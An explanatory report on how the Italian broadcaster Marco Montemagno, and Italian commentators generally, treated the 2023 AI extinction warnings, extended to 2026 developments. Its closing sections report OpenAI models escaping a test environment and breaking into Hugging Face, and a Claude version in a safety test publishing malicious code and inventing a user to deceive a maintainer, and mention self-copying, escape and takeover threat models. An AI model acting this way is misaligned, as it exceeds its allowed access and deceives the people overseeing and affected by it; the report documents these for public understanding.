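# Marco Montemagno on the AI risk warnings of 2023

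## Who is Marco Montemagno, and whom does he speak to?

Marco Montemagno is an Italian digital entrepreneur and broadcaster who explains technology and business to a general audience, mostly in online videos. In spring 2023, some AI researchers and company heads warned publicly that AI could endanger humanity. This report examines what he told Italian viewers about those warnings, and whether he considered them sincere, exaggerated, or a self-serving strategy.

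### Career

Marco Montemagno has a background in law and has worked on the web for nearly two decades, according to *Inspirational Talk with Marco Montemagno*, an account by Italy's H-FARM College of his visit to its students. His first well-known company was Blogosfere, a network of blogs that he co-founded and ran as chief executive. He told FinSMEs, a business news site, that the network selected experts, who each opened a blog. Populis later bought Blogosfere, according to *Marco Montemagno*, a profile by Celebrity Speakers, an agency that hires him out for talks.

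In addition to writing the blogs, he curated and presented *Reporter Diffuso*, a Saturday-morning programme about the internet on Sky's Italian news channel, Sky TG24, for seven years. Interviews were a large part of his work in those years. His profile on Clarity.fm, a site where people book calls with advisers, lists interviews with Al Gore, Jeff Bezos, MIT Media Lab founder Nicholas Negroponte and former Microsoft head Steve Ballmer, the last before an audience of 1,500. He also founded Reboot Italy, which introduced politicians to new media and technology.

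In June 2013 he ran the Digital Domination Summit, a series of interviews with marketing and self-improvement authors such as Seth Godin and Tony Robbins. He told FinSMEs that it had no business model. He used what he had learned from it to start SuperSummit, which held free live events online and had what he described as a community of 50,000 people. In the same year he founded StartupItalia, an online platform for students and entrepreneurs, according to Zonebourse's *Marco Montemagno*, an entry on a financial data site. The entry also lists him as the founder of Up, a Milan company that sells professional training and coaching. It lists his positions at both companies as former ones, and Filippo Satolli has been Up's chief executive since 2022.

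In 2017, Montemagno founded another company, 4books, in Florence with Paolo Barberis. It offers short text and audio summaries of business, psychology and self-help books. *Marco Montemagno*, a short biography on the book-recommendation site Read This Twice, lists two more ventures, Slashers and The Update. He has also written books, including *People are Media* (2018), *Codice Montemagno* (2019) and *Tutto Montemagno* (2021).

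Montemagno interviews knowledgeable people and explains what they know in words a busy person can follow. This work is not AI research, so his opinion of the 2023 warnings would be poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. It would be better evidence of how the warnings reached Italians who do not read research papers or follow American technology news.

### Format and audience

YouTube is his largest channel. According to *Who is Marco Montemagno?*, a profile by the influencer-marketing company Favikon, he posts about 16 videos a month there, a mix of tutorials, interviews and discussions of current topics in business and technology. He also makes short videos for TikTok, writes a newsletter and publishes a podcast, *Il Podcast di Marco Montemagno*.

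Among other things, Montemagno summarises other people's material and adds practical advice. In April 2019, for example, he recommended *Trillion Dollar Coach*, a management book by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and two co-authors, and linked to what he called "my video notes and lessons learned". A presenter who summarises a book or a public letter clearly and with energy can easily sound as if he agrees with it, so only remarks in which Montemagno himself passes judgement can count as his views.

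The exact size of his audience is uncertain. H-FARM College gave 885,000 YouTube subscribers, 680,000 Instagram followers and 200,000 newsletter subscribers. These figures are apparently from autumn 2024, since H-FARM dates his public talk on its campus to 24 October of that year. Favikon has almost the same numbers for those three (887,000 on YouTube) and adds 450,400 followers on TikTok, 375,000 on LinkedIn and 67,600 on Twitter. It also credits him with more than 3 million followers in all, but its counts for the five social networks add up to just under 2.5 million, and many people presumably follow him on more than one.

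These counts all date from after the warnings. Favikon reports that the YouTube channel is gaining 2,600 subscribers a month. At that pace it would have had around 840,000 in spring 2023, though this is only an extrapolation from a single month's growth. The Read This Twice biography, which is undated but appears beside the 2019 post, already claims a following of 2 million, so his total following was probably higher than that when the warnings appeared.

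Not all of Montemagno's followers watch each video, though. Favikon measured an average of about 1,200 interactions per YouTube video, equal to 0.13% of his subscriber count. Many people watch without interacting, so a video's audience is certainly larger than 1,200, but it may be far smaller than his 887,000 subscribers. He had the means to reach a great many Italians in 2023, but confirming that a particular video on AI did so would require its view count.

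### What he sells

Montemagno offers a lot for free, including the SuperSummit events and the H-FARM talk on technology, business and AI. But he also earns money from an audience that wants to keep up with technology. Celebrity Speakers' *Marco Montemagno Keynote Speaker, Virtual Event Speaker* advertises him at a guide fee of more than £20,000. He speaks in Italian or English on subjects including technology trends, entrepreneurship and online marketing, and the agency offers clients "practical insights into artificial intelligence". It also lists two of his ventures: Monty!, a platform for innovation and future skills, and Superheroes, a community and media project about entrepreneurship.

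4books has also moved into AI products. Nana Bianca's *The artificial intelligence that guides your personal growth*, a promotional article on a company blog, describes Coach AI, an assistant that answers questions using the company's book digests, podcasts and newsletters. It is less clear how involved Montemagno still is. App Store's *4books*, the listing for the company's app, calls him the founder, but he is not among the five board members Nana Bianca names.

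Viewers might reasonably keep Montemagno's business interests in mind when he talks about AI. Companies pay him to help them with new technology, so he has a reason to keep them curious rather than frightened, and could be tempted to dismiss a warning about human extinction. But alarming videos attract clicks, and people who believe that AI is about to upend everything may be readier to pay for a course or a talk about it. Because these interests conflict, nobody can use them to predict what he would say about the warnings, much less to show that he would say it in bad faith.

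The agency's page and the article about Coach AI are undated, and the H-FARM talk came a year and a half after the warnings, so they do not establish that he had anything to sell in connection with AI in spring 2023. His commercial interests are still a reason to examine his arguments, which a viewer can check, and to rely less on his general tone.

### ChatGPT and the language model behind it

The warnings came a few months after most Italians first heard of ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Scholars soon wrote about it too. *OpenAI e ChatGPT* (Morriello, 2023), published in an Italian journal of digital culture, critically profiles the company and its main products.

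ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. After the words "the capital of Italy is", a good model gives "Rome" a high probability and "Tuesday" a very low one. To write an answer, the program picks a likely word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, during which the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of existing writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable.

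Italy's data protection authority gave a similar definition in a decision on OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024). According to the authority, the method works because human languages are highly redundant, with words occurring in patterns, and a model that has captured enough of these patterns can produce text that is practically impossible to tell from a person's. OpenAI told the authority that its training text came from the public internet, licensed material, users and paid trainers.

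This procedure does not guarantee that a probable sentence is true. The model can produce a false statement about a real person as fluently as a correct one, which was one of the authority's complaints.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Paying ChatGPT customers could use it, while the free version ran on the older GPT-3.5. The same month, the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Italians who had tried only the free ChatGPT had not yet used GPT-4, and they would soon be unable to use ChatGPT at all.

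### The suspension in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that users might also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The data protection authority, usually known as the Garante, opened an investigation on its own initiative and soon raised objections that went well beyond the bug. It said OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected and had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI meant it for users over 13.

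The authority's president issued an urgent order on 30 March, and the full board ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The order limited what OpenAI could do with the data of people in Italy, but many people remember it as a ban, and the news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) announced a "stop" to ChatGPT on 31 March. OpenAI responded by blocking access for Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that it would "of course defer" to the Italian government, though he believed the company was complying with privacy law, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

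In a press release of 12 April, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the authority set conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy. OpenAI had until the end of the month to publish a clear notice about its use of data, let people object to that use, offer them a way to have false information about themselves corrected or deleted, and ask users their age. On 28 April, OpenAI wrote that it had done what the authority required by that deadline, although it said it was still studying the problem of correcting false information. ChatGPT was available in Italy again the same day, as ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported.

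The dispute continued during the later warnings. In mid-May OpenAI bought space in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa* to tell Italians how it used their data, and the authority objected strongly because the company had not agreed the campaign with it first. On 31 May OpenAI sent the authority its ideas for checking users' ages. The day before, the Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

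The legal case ended without resolving the original complaints. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. OpenAI challenged the decision, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

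### What "extinction risk" means

Italians heard about the privacy order and the first of the warnings in the same week. The news site Blitz Quotidiano began its report on the order by saying that it came just as many experts were raising the alarm about AI. The two have very little in common, though the timing made them easy to confuse. The authority was concerned with what a company had already done with people's data, while extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all human beings.

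People who take that possibility seriously are generally worried about later, much more capable systems, not the ChatGPT of 2023. One fear is that such a system would pursue aims that conflict with human survival, and that people would be unable to correct it or switch it off. Another is that someone would use it deliberately, for example to design a disease. A person can call extinction a risk, think it unlikely, and still want governments to work hard to prevent it, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

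An Italian video from April 2023 about "the dangers of AI" or "the ChatGPT block" might be entirely about privacy, jobs or false information. A commentator could also think the Garante's order absurd and the extinction warnings right, or the reverse. Montemagno's remarks about AI that spring are therefore relevant here only if they were about the extinction warnings.

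## What did Montemagno tell viewers about each warning?

Searches found no statement by Montemagno on any of the four main warnings of spring 2023: the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate, and the extinction statement. The searches paired his name with the Italian words for "letter", "pause" and "extinction", and with the names of Hinton, Altman and Elon Musk. They did not cover his YouTube videos, podcast episodes, newsletter or LinkedIn posts. He may well have discussed the warnings there, since those are the most likely places.

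Descriptions of his AI talks don't show what he said about the warnings. H-FARM reported none of his opinions from the October 2024 talk. Celebrity Speakers advertises talks that encourage "adaptability, curiosity and long-term thinking", which is compatible with almost any view of extinction risk.

The four warnings differed in their claims and requests, and Italian news reports blurred some of these differences. Anyone who does find a video by Montemagno on the subject will need to compare it with the original warnings.

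### The pause letter

The pause letter reached the news on 29 March 2023. Its signatories wrote that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks to society and humanity (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). They said laboratories were in an out-of-control race to build digital minds that nobody, not even their creators, could understand, predict or control. They also asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away all jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us. The letter does not use the word "extinction", though the last of these questions comes close to the idea.

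The six-month pause was to cover every laboratory, and outsiders had to be able to verify it. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers would use the time to agree on safety rules for advanced AI and help governments design regulation. Independent experts would check that developers followed the safety rules. Research would shift towards making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to understand. The signatories said explicitly that they were not calling for a halt to AI development in general.

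Headlines focused on Musk, as in Perrigo's (2023) *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. But the names at the top of the list also included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. AI Italia's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* also lists, among others, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang and Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Emad Mostaque signed too, although his company, Stability AI, was building AI systems.

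More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by 29 March, and more than 30,000 by September, according to The Guardian's *AI-focused tech firms locked in ‘race to the bottom’, warns MIT professor* (2023). Some early signatures turned out to be fake, and some researchers cited in the letter objected to how it used their findings, SiliconANGLE reported.

Several Italian reports got the request wrong. *L'appello di Musk e mille esperti*, which includes an interview with an Italian signatory, Professor Talia of the University of Calabria, reported that the letter sought to stop the training of GPT-4. But GPT-4 was already out, and the pause concerned later systems. CNOS-FAP's *Elon Musk e altri 1.000 leader della Silicon Valley* (2023), a press report on the website of a vocational-training organisation, described a pause for advanced systems "such as ChatGPT". It also attributed the phrase "dangerous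 arms race" to the signatories, as did Blitz Quotidiano. The phrase in the letter is "dangerous race".

These mistakes mattered more in Italy than elsewhere, because a viewer who had heard that Musk wanted to stop ChatGPT could easily have thought the privacy order was a response to the letter.

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, helped make systems like ChatGPT possible. *The New York Times* reported on 1 May that he had left Google after a decade there. He gave his age, 75, as one reason for leaving. Another, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, was that he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

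Hinton had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or further, but he no longer did. He told the BBC that many copies of the same digital model can each learn something different and share it instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. People have to teach each other slowly, by talking and writing.

Hinton's more immediate worries were fake text, images and video, and job losses, and he partly regretted his contribution to the field, according to The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton quits Google and warns over dangers* (2023). He had no petition or detailed policy proposal, but he told *The New York Times* that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

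The same day, Hinton rejected the suggestion that he was a whistleblower exposing his employer. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and that Google had "acted very responsibly". The Italian newspaper L'Unione Sarda reported both points in *The godfather of artificial intelligence leaves Google*. Hinton also said that AI systems were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he knew, but "may soon be". The newspaper's subheading reported this forecast less carefully, leaving out the "may".

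### Altman at the Senate

Sam Altman testified on 16 May before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. Altman said that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released so far vastly outweighed the risks, and that more powerful systems would need government oversight.

Extinction came up only indirectly. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not told the senators his worst fear. When pressed, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology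 went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Viewers who saw only that exchange would not have learned whether Altman thought AI could kill everyone.

His requests were much more specific. He proposed a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke the rules. He wanted safety standards that included tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent experts to check whether models met the standards. He did not endorse the six-month pause, though he told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

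### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the extinction statement on 30 May. The statement, which Futurism printed in full, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and then compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or date for extinction and doesn't explain how it would happen. The signatories did not ask for a pause, a law or a new agency. The Center said it kept the text short to open up discussion and to show how many experts shared the concern.

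The signatories included several people who were building the technology. Altman signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and executives of Anthropic, another leading AI company. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, and some signatories came from outside computer science, such as the Harvard legal scholar Laurence Tribe. The new statement required nothing of Altman and Hassabis, whereas the pause letter, which neither had signed, would have required their companies to stop some of their work.

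Reports made the sentence stronger or weaker than it was. The headline of Bove's *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) put the risk "on par with" pandemics and nuclear warfare. The signatories had compared the priority each risk deserved, without saying how likely each was. In Italy, L'Indipendente's *L'ipocrisia del «rischio di estinzione» denunciato dai boss dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2023) said the company heads had compared AI's future danger to "the 2019 pandemic", if not to nuclear weapons. Covid-19 killed millions of people but came nowhere near causing human extinction, so this comparison makes the warning sound much milder than it was.

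## Were the warnings sincere, exaggerated or strategic?

Some Italian commentators accused the people behind the warnings of hypocrisy, others called them alarmists, and a few signed alongside them. These reactions reflect three views. One is that the warnings were sincere, and that the people behind them believed what they said and wanted governments and companies to act. Another is that the warnings exaggerated the danger, whatever those people believed. The third is that the warnings were strategic and served those people's interests, such as publicity, favourable rules or time to catch up with rivals.

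A person's warning can be sincere, exaggerated and strategic at once. A company head may sincerely fear AI, overestimate the danger and still prefer rules that suit the company. The strategic reading rules out sincerity only if it includes the claim that the signatories did not believe what they signed.

No remark by Montemagno about the warnings has turned up, so it isn't known whether he considered them sincere, exaggerated or strategic. The Italians who did comment include journalists, academics and members of Nexa, a mailing list at the Polytechnic University of Turin.

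### The strategic reading

Walter Ferri, who writes about technology for L'Indipendente, accused the company heads who signed the extinction statement of hypocrisy. He argued that their single sentence implied that the AI products already on sale are sound and that people should save their worries for a hazy future. Lawmakers who accept this may pay less attention to how companies handle the data behind their models, or to the possibility that a few firms will control what the public can read.

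Ferri also thought that industry leaders tend to propose laws that don't hurt their own business. His main example was Altman, who called for new rules but was openly irritated by the AI Act, the European Union's AI law, which was still being negotiated. Altman and some of his colleagues preferred an international watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ferri noted that critics often call that agency passive and not independent enough, and that it cannot force governments to keep their agreements.

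Ferri had made a similar case against Musk two months earlier, in L'Indipendente's *Elon Musk contro le intelligenze artificiali*. He wrote that a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would bind only Google and OpenAI, and that Musk was starting an AI project to compete with both. He added that the Musk Foundation supplied almost all of the Future of Life Institute's money. Musk had also helped to fund OpenAI in 2015 and, according to the news site Semafor, had tried and failed to take full control of it in 2018. Musk therefore had a commercial reason to want OpenAI to slow down, and possibly a personal one.

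This is a good reason to distrust Musk's warnings, but a weaker one to distrust the letter. Ferri himself acknowledged that Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, before OpenAI existed. Bengio and Russell also signed, and neither was building a rival to GPT-4. Anyone who sincerely thought more capable systems were the danger would also have drawn the line just above the best system then available.

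Daniela Tafani of the University of Pisa wrote on 31 March 2023, in the Nexa thread *Un'alternativa a Pause Giant AI Experiments*, that the signatories of the pause letter talked about phantom future risks as if they had not noticed the real harm they were causing. Her argument doesn't depend on anyone's finances. The harms she described were the exploitation of people, data and natural resources, and the release of deliberately deceptive tools that pollute public information and manipulate inexperienced users.

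In April she went further and described even the call for new regulation as part of the narrative. She recommended a speech by Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argued that consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law already applied to AI. The belief that AI was unregulated, he said, helped only the companies that had no interest in complying. Tafani could also have cited Italy, where the Garante had just acted against OpenAI under existing privacy law. As an example of how talk of safety can serve a company, Bedoya noted that OpenAI had withheld the model's size, hardware and training data from its technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety.

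Other Nexa members shared English-language articles with much the same complaint, including *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). Another, *Don't listen to the 'godfather of AI'* (Marx, 2023), accused Hinton of distracting people with fantasies.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that attention to future risks reduces attention to present ones. The signatories of the pause letter themselves raised propaganda and job losses, and asked for companies to be liable for harm caused by AI. The Garante kept pursuing OpenAI throughout the warnings. Even if the public was distracted, that would not prove anyone intended it. Present harm is also no evidence that worse harm isn't coming.

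Giuseppe Attardi, also at Pisa, was concerned instead with the power of large technology companies. He called the moratorium a fig leaf because it would do nothing for researchers who lacked the computing power to train large models, and he wanted public money for them instead. His objection would stand even if every signatory were sincere.

### The exaggerated reading

The signatories of the pause letter wrote that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". One Nexa subscriber called this false, and objected that the research cited for it came from investors in OpenAI and had not been peer reviewed. On this view, people who said they wanted to slow the race were advertising the leading company's product. The objection was a fair criticism of the letter's evidence, but the signatories' case depended more on where the technology was heading than on what GPT-4 could already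 do.

Tomaso Poggio, a pioneer of AI research who directs the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, said he did not believe in a true existential risk from a "bad computer" that wants to dominate humanity, as in science fiction. In the same June 2023 interview, published in FBK Magazine as *Comprendere l'IA*, he called false information the subtler danger. Poggio had worked on machine learning since few people believed in it, so Hinton's expertise alone can't settle whether the danger is real.

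Yet Poggio also said that deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT, relies on gadgets that work for reasons researchers don't fully understand. He compared this to electricity, which people had been using since Volta, some 60 years before Maxwell's equations explained it. The signatories cited this lack of understanding as a reason to pause, while Poggio considered it a normal stage in the history of science. His view is reassuring only if mistakes made in the meantime are small enough to correct.

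Magni (2023) responded to Hinton's departure from Google with a philosophical objection in *Intelligenza artificiale, fra paure infondate e veri rischi*, an article in a Catholic daily. He relied on Philip Larrey, an American priest who teaches logic at the Pontifical Lateran University. According to Larrey, an AI system can only choose the best of several options, while a real decision requires a will, which no machine will ever have. But a chess program also only chooses among moves, and it beats every human player. A system without a will in Larrey's sense could still choose very effective means to a harmful end. Magni did worry about people misusing AI, for example in courts that let it write their judgments.

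The most extreme warning of that spring came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it understated the problem. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he predicted that if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted to shut down all the large computer clusters that train AI, including those run by governments and armies, and to enforce the shutdown with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary.

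Gianluca Riccio, an advertising creative director who runs a website about the future, wrote about this on the blog of Beppe Grillo, the comedian who co-founded Italy's Five Star Movement. He presented it as a proposal to bomb data centres because nothing else could stop AI. Riccio found Yudkowsky's fears hysterical and called him a "catastrofista" (doom-monger). He then partly withdrew the dismissal, writing that if someone who has spent his life studying a danger says it is getting close, his opinion may be worth hearing. Riccio recommended ethics and care, without fear.

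Nexa members discussed the same article. Marco Fioretti did not rule out that AI could wreck society, but he doubted that machines would physically exterminate people, since people would first have to give them control of the wrong buttons. He worried more about uncontrolled adoption, because he thought plugging GPT-4 into every industry would do great damage even if companies never trained anything beyond it. J. C. De Martin, who had shared the article, answered that despite its hyperbole it might help people see that a technology needs proper study before it is given to millions. Fioretti replied that impossible claims only made it harder for people like the two of them to be heard.

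Most of the other warnings don't depend on Yudkowsky's near-certainty, which is easy to reject. In a survey that Bedoya mentioned in his speech, the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Governments prepare for disasters much less likely than that. To show that the extinction statement was exaggerated, a critic would therefore have to argue that the risk is negligible, not just unlikely. None of these Italian critics tried to estimate it.

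### The sincere reading

Hinton's resignation is the best evidence of sincerity from 2023, since he gave up a job, whereas Altman and Hassabis gave up very little by signing the extinction statement. His age also played a part in his decision, as La Voce di New York (2023) reported, and leaving a job at 75 is a smaller sacrifice than leaving one at 45. Still, he had little to gain from criticizing his life's work. He has even said that people might have been better off never developing AI, according to TechRadar's *'It might be that we would have been better off'*.

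L'Indipendente's *Il padrino dell'intelligenza artificiale lascia Google* (2023) attributed Geoffrey Hinton's departure to his deep concern about ruthless competition between Google, Microsoft and international powers. The outlet called the company heads hypocrites but apparently believed Hinton, who had just left one of their companies.

Many signatories of the pause letter were academics with no AI product to sell. Domenico Talia said in *L'appello di Musk e mille esperti* that innovation can't be stopped, but that this was an exceptional case because even the creators of these systems did not know what the systems could do. He said the big private companies cared only about Wall Street. In May 2023, Bengio similarly called the companies' competition "unhealthy" and the race "a vicious circle" (Fortune, 2023).

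Talia feared job losses, disinformation and programs slipping out of control, so his signature is not evidence that he believed in extinction risk. His sincerity also does not show that he was right. He thought GPT-5 might be ready within a few months, but OpenAI did not release it until August 2025. Poggio, who disagreed with him, was presumably just as sincere. Even if Talia, a professor in Calabria, was honest, that is not evidence that a chief executive in San Francisco was.

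### Why nobody paused

No laboratory stopped its work in response to the pause letter. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who organised it, told The Guardian that he had never expected any to. He said many company leaders had privately told him they wanted a pause but could not stop alone, because their rivals would carry on. He still considered the letter a success because it had made expressing alarm about AI socially acceptable.

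Giovanni Biscuolo replied on Nexa that these executives apparently wanted people to believe they had a pathological addiction, but he suspected they were just taking the public for fools.

Both explanations fit the facts, because a leader who feared AI and one who only pretended to would both keep working if stopping alone meant losing to a competitor. Tegmark's account is second-hand, and an executive had good reason to sound worried when talking to him. A better test is whether these leaders supported rules that would bind everyone, including themselves. Neither explanation shows whether the danger was exaggerated.

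The AI Act was such a test, and OpenAI did poorly on it. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the law, and had argued in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk. This supports Ferri's claim that company heads like regulation best when it spares their own products, but it doesn't prove that Altman's fears were fake. He had asked the US Senate to require licences for systems above a certain level of capability. A person can consistently think that future models need strict control and that GPT-3 does not, although that position was also very convenient for a company selling GPT-3.

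### The 2025 call to ban superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger demand. It asked governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it reliably and keep it under control. According to L'Indipendente's *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la Superintelligenza Artificiale*, more than 800 people had signed, including Wozniak, Prince Harry and the American political strategist Steve Bannon.

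The Italian signatories included the journalist Riccardo Luna; Paolo Benanti, a priest who chairs Italy's commission on algorithms; and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who played a key part in drafting the AI Act. Benifei's signature is awkward for Tafani's argument, because he had spent years on a law about AI systems already in use and evidently did not think that worrying about superintelligence would undermine it.

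Ferri was again the critic, but this time he objected mainly that the institute's fears were premature. He granted, at least for the sake of argument, that it had the best intentions. He wrote that superintelligence appeared extremely remote and that language models might never lead to it. None of the signatories he named ran a leading AI company, so it would have been harder to accuse them of self-interest.

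### The warnings of 2026

Hinton had not changed his mind by November 2026. In Toronto he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the same event, saw a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. When Channel 4 News asked Hinton whether AI might exterminate humanity, he said there was "a significant chance" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*).

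Bengio argues that companies are racing to have AI models design their successors, and that this is absurd because the companies can't trust those models. He has acted on this view by developing a different kind of AI, which would make honest predictions and which he hopes to turn into a safe agent. Critics doubt that it would work as intended or arrive in time. Both men have now repeated their warnings for more than three years, which makes it hard to believe that they only wanted brief publicity, though it doesn't make the warnings more accurate.

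The evidence about company heads is more mixed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. All three now led or owned AI companies that a real slowdown would affect. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument partly supports those who found the pause letter premature, though he is not a neutral judge, because Anthropic would have had to stop work too.

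A few days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left the industry after working for OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. His account is unusually good evidence that the fear inside the companies is real, because he was attacking them and had no reason to flatter them. It also makes their conduct look worse, because if he is right, they have kept building AI despite sincerely believing in the danger.

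The warnings have not driven investors away. Anthropic, which had not yet made a net profit, sold shares on the stock market that autumn even though Amodei had said that AI could wipe out humanity. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and MIT fellow, told Kennedy that buying the shares felt like catching "the last plane out of Saigon", a last chance to make money before things got really bad. If frightened investors buy anyway, a company loses little by talking down its own product, which weakens the common argument that it would do so only if it meant it. According to Ingham (2026), in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*, OpenAI put off its own stock offering until 2027 at about the time Altman backed the slowdown, but there is no sign that it did so for safety reasons.

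In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, give outside evaluators access to companies, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Anthropic had already given such evaluators access. These proposals go well beyond signing a one-sentence statement, and they would restrict his own company. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought the plan fell far short of what the danger required, and called for a pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiated a slowdown with China. Amodei's proposals would leave Anthropic in business and probably still in the lead, so they fit both a cynical and an admiring view of him.

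### How far AI has moved past GPT-4

The view that the warnings were exaggerated has held up worst where it relied on the limits of the technology. As Amodei noted, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. In 2026, he wrote, AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain" and had begun to help build its own successors. The signatories of the pause letter had poor evidence for "human-competitive" AI in March 2023, as the Nexa subscriber said, but they were right about the direction AI was taking. Ferri's description of superintelligence as extremely remote already looks doubtful a year later.

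Two incidents in 2026 also bear on Fioretti's argument that people would have to hand AI the wrong buttons. The Times of Israel reported that OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a code-sharing site. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a version of Anthropic's Claude published malicious code in a real software project, then invented a user to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told either system to do this. But people had given the Claude system internet access and switched off some of its safeguards, which partly supports Fioretti's argument.

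Neither incident hurt anyone, and the institute reported no lasting harm from its test. They are evidence that AI systems can pursue a goal in ways their developers did not intend and deceive people who get in the way. Larrey's argument about the will gave no reason to expect this. To kill all human beings, a system would need far greater abilities, and every attempt to stop it would have to fail. Amodei worried that in the following 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far smaller disaster than extinction.
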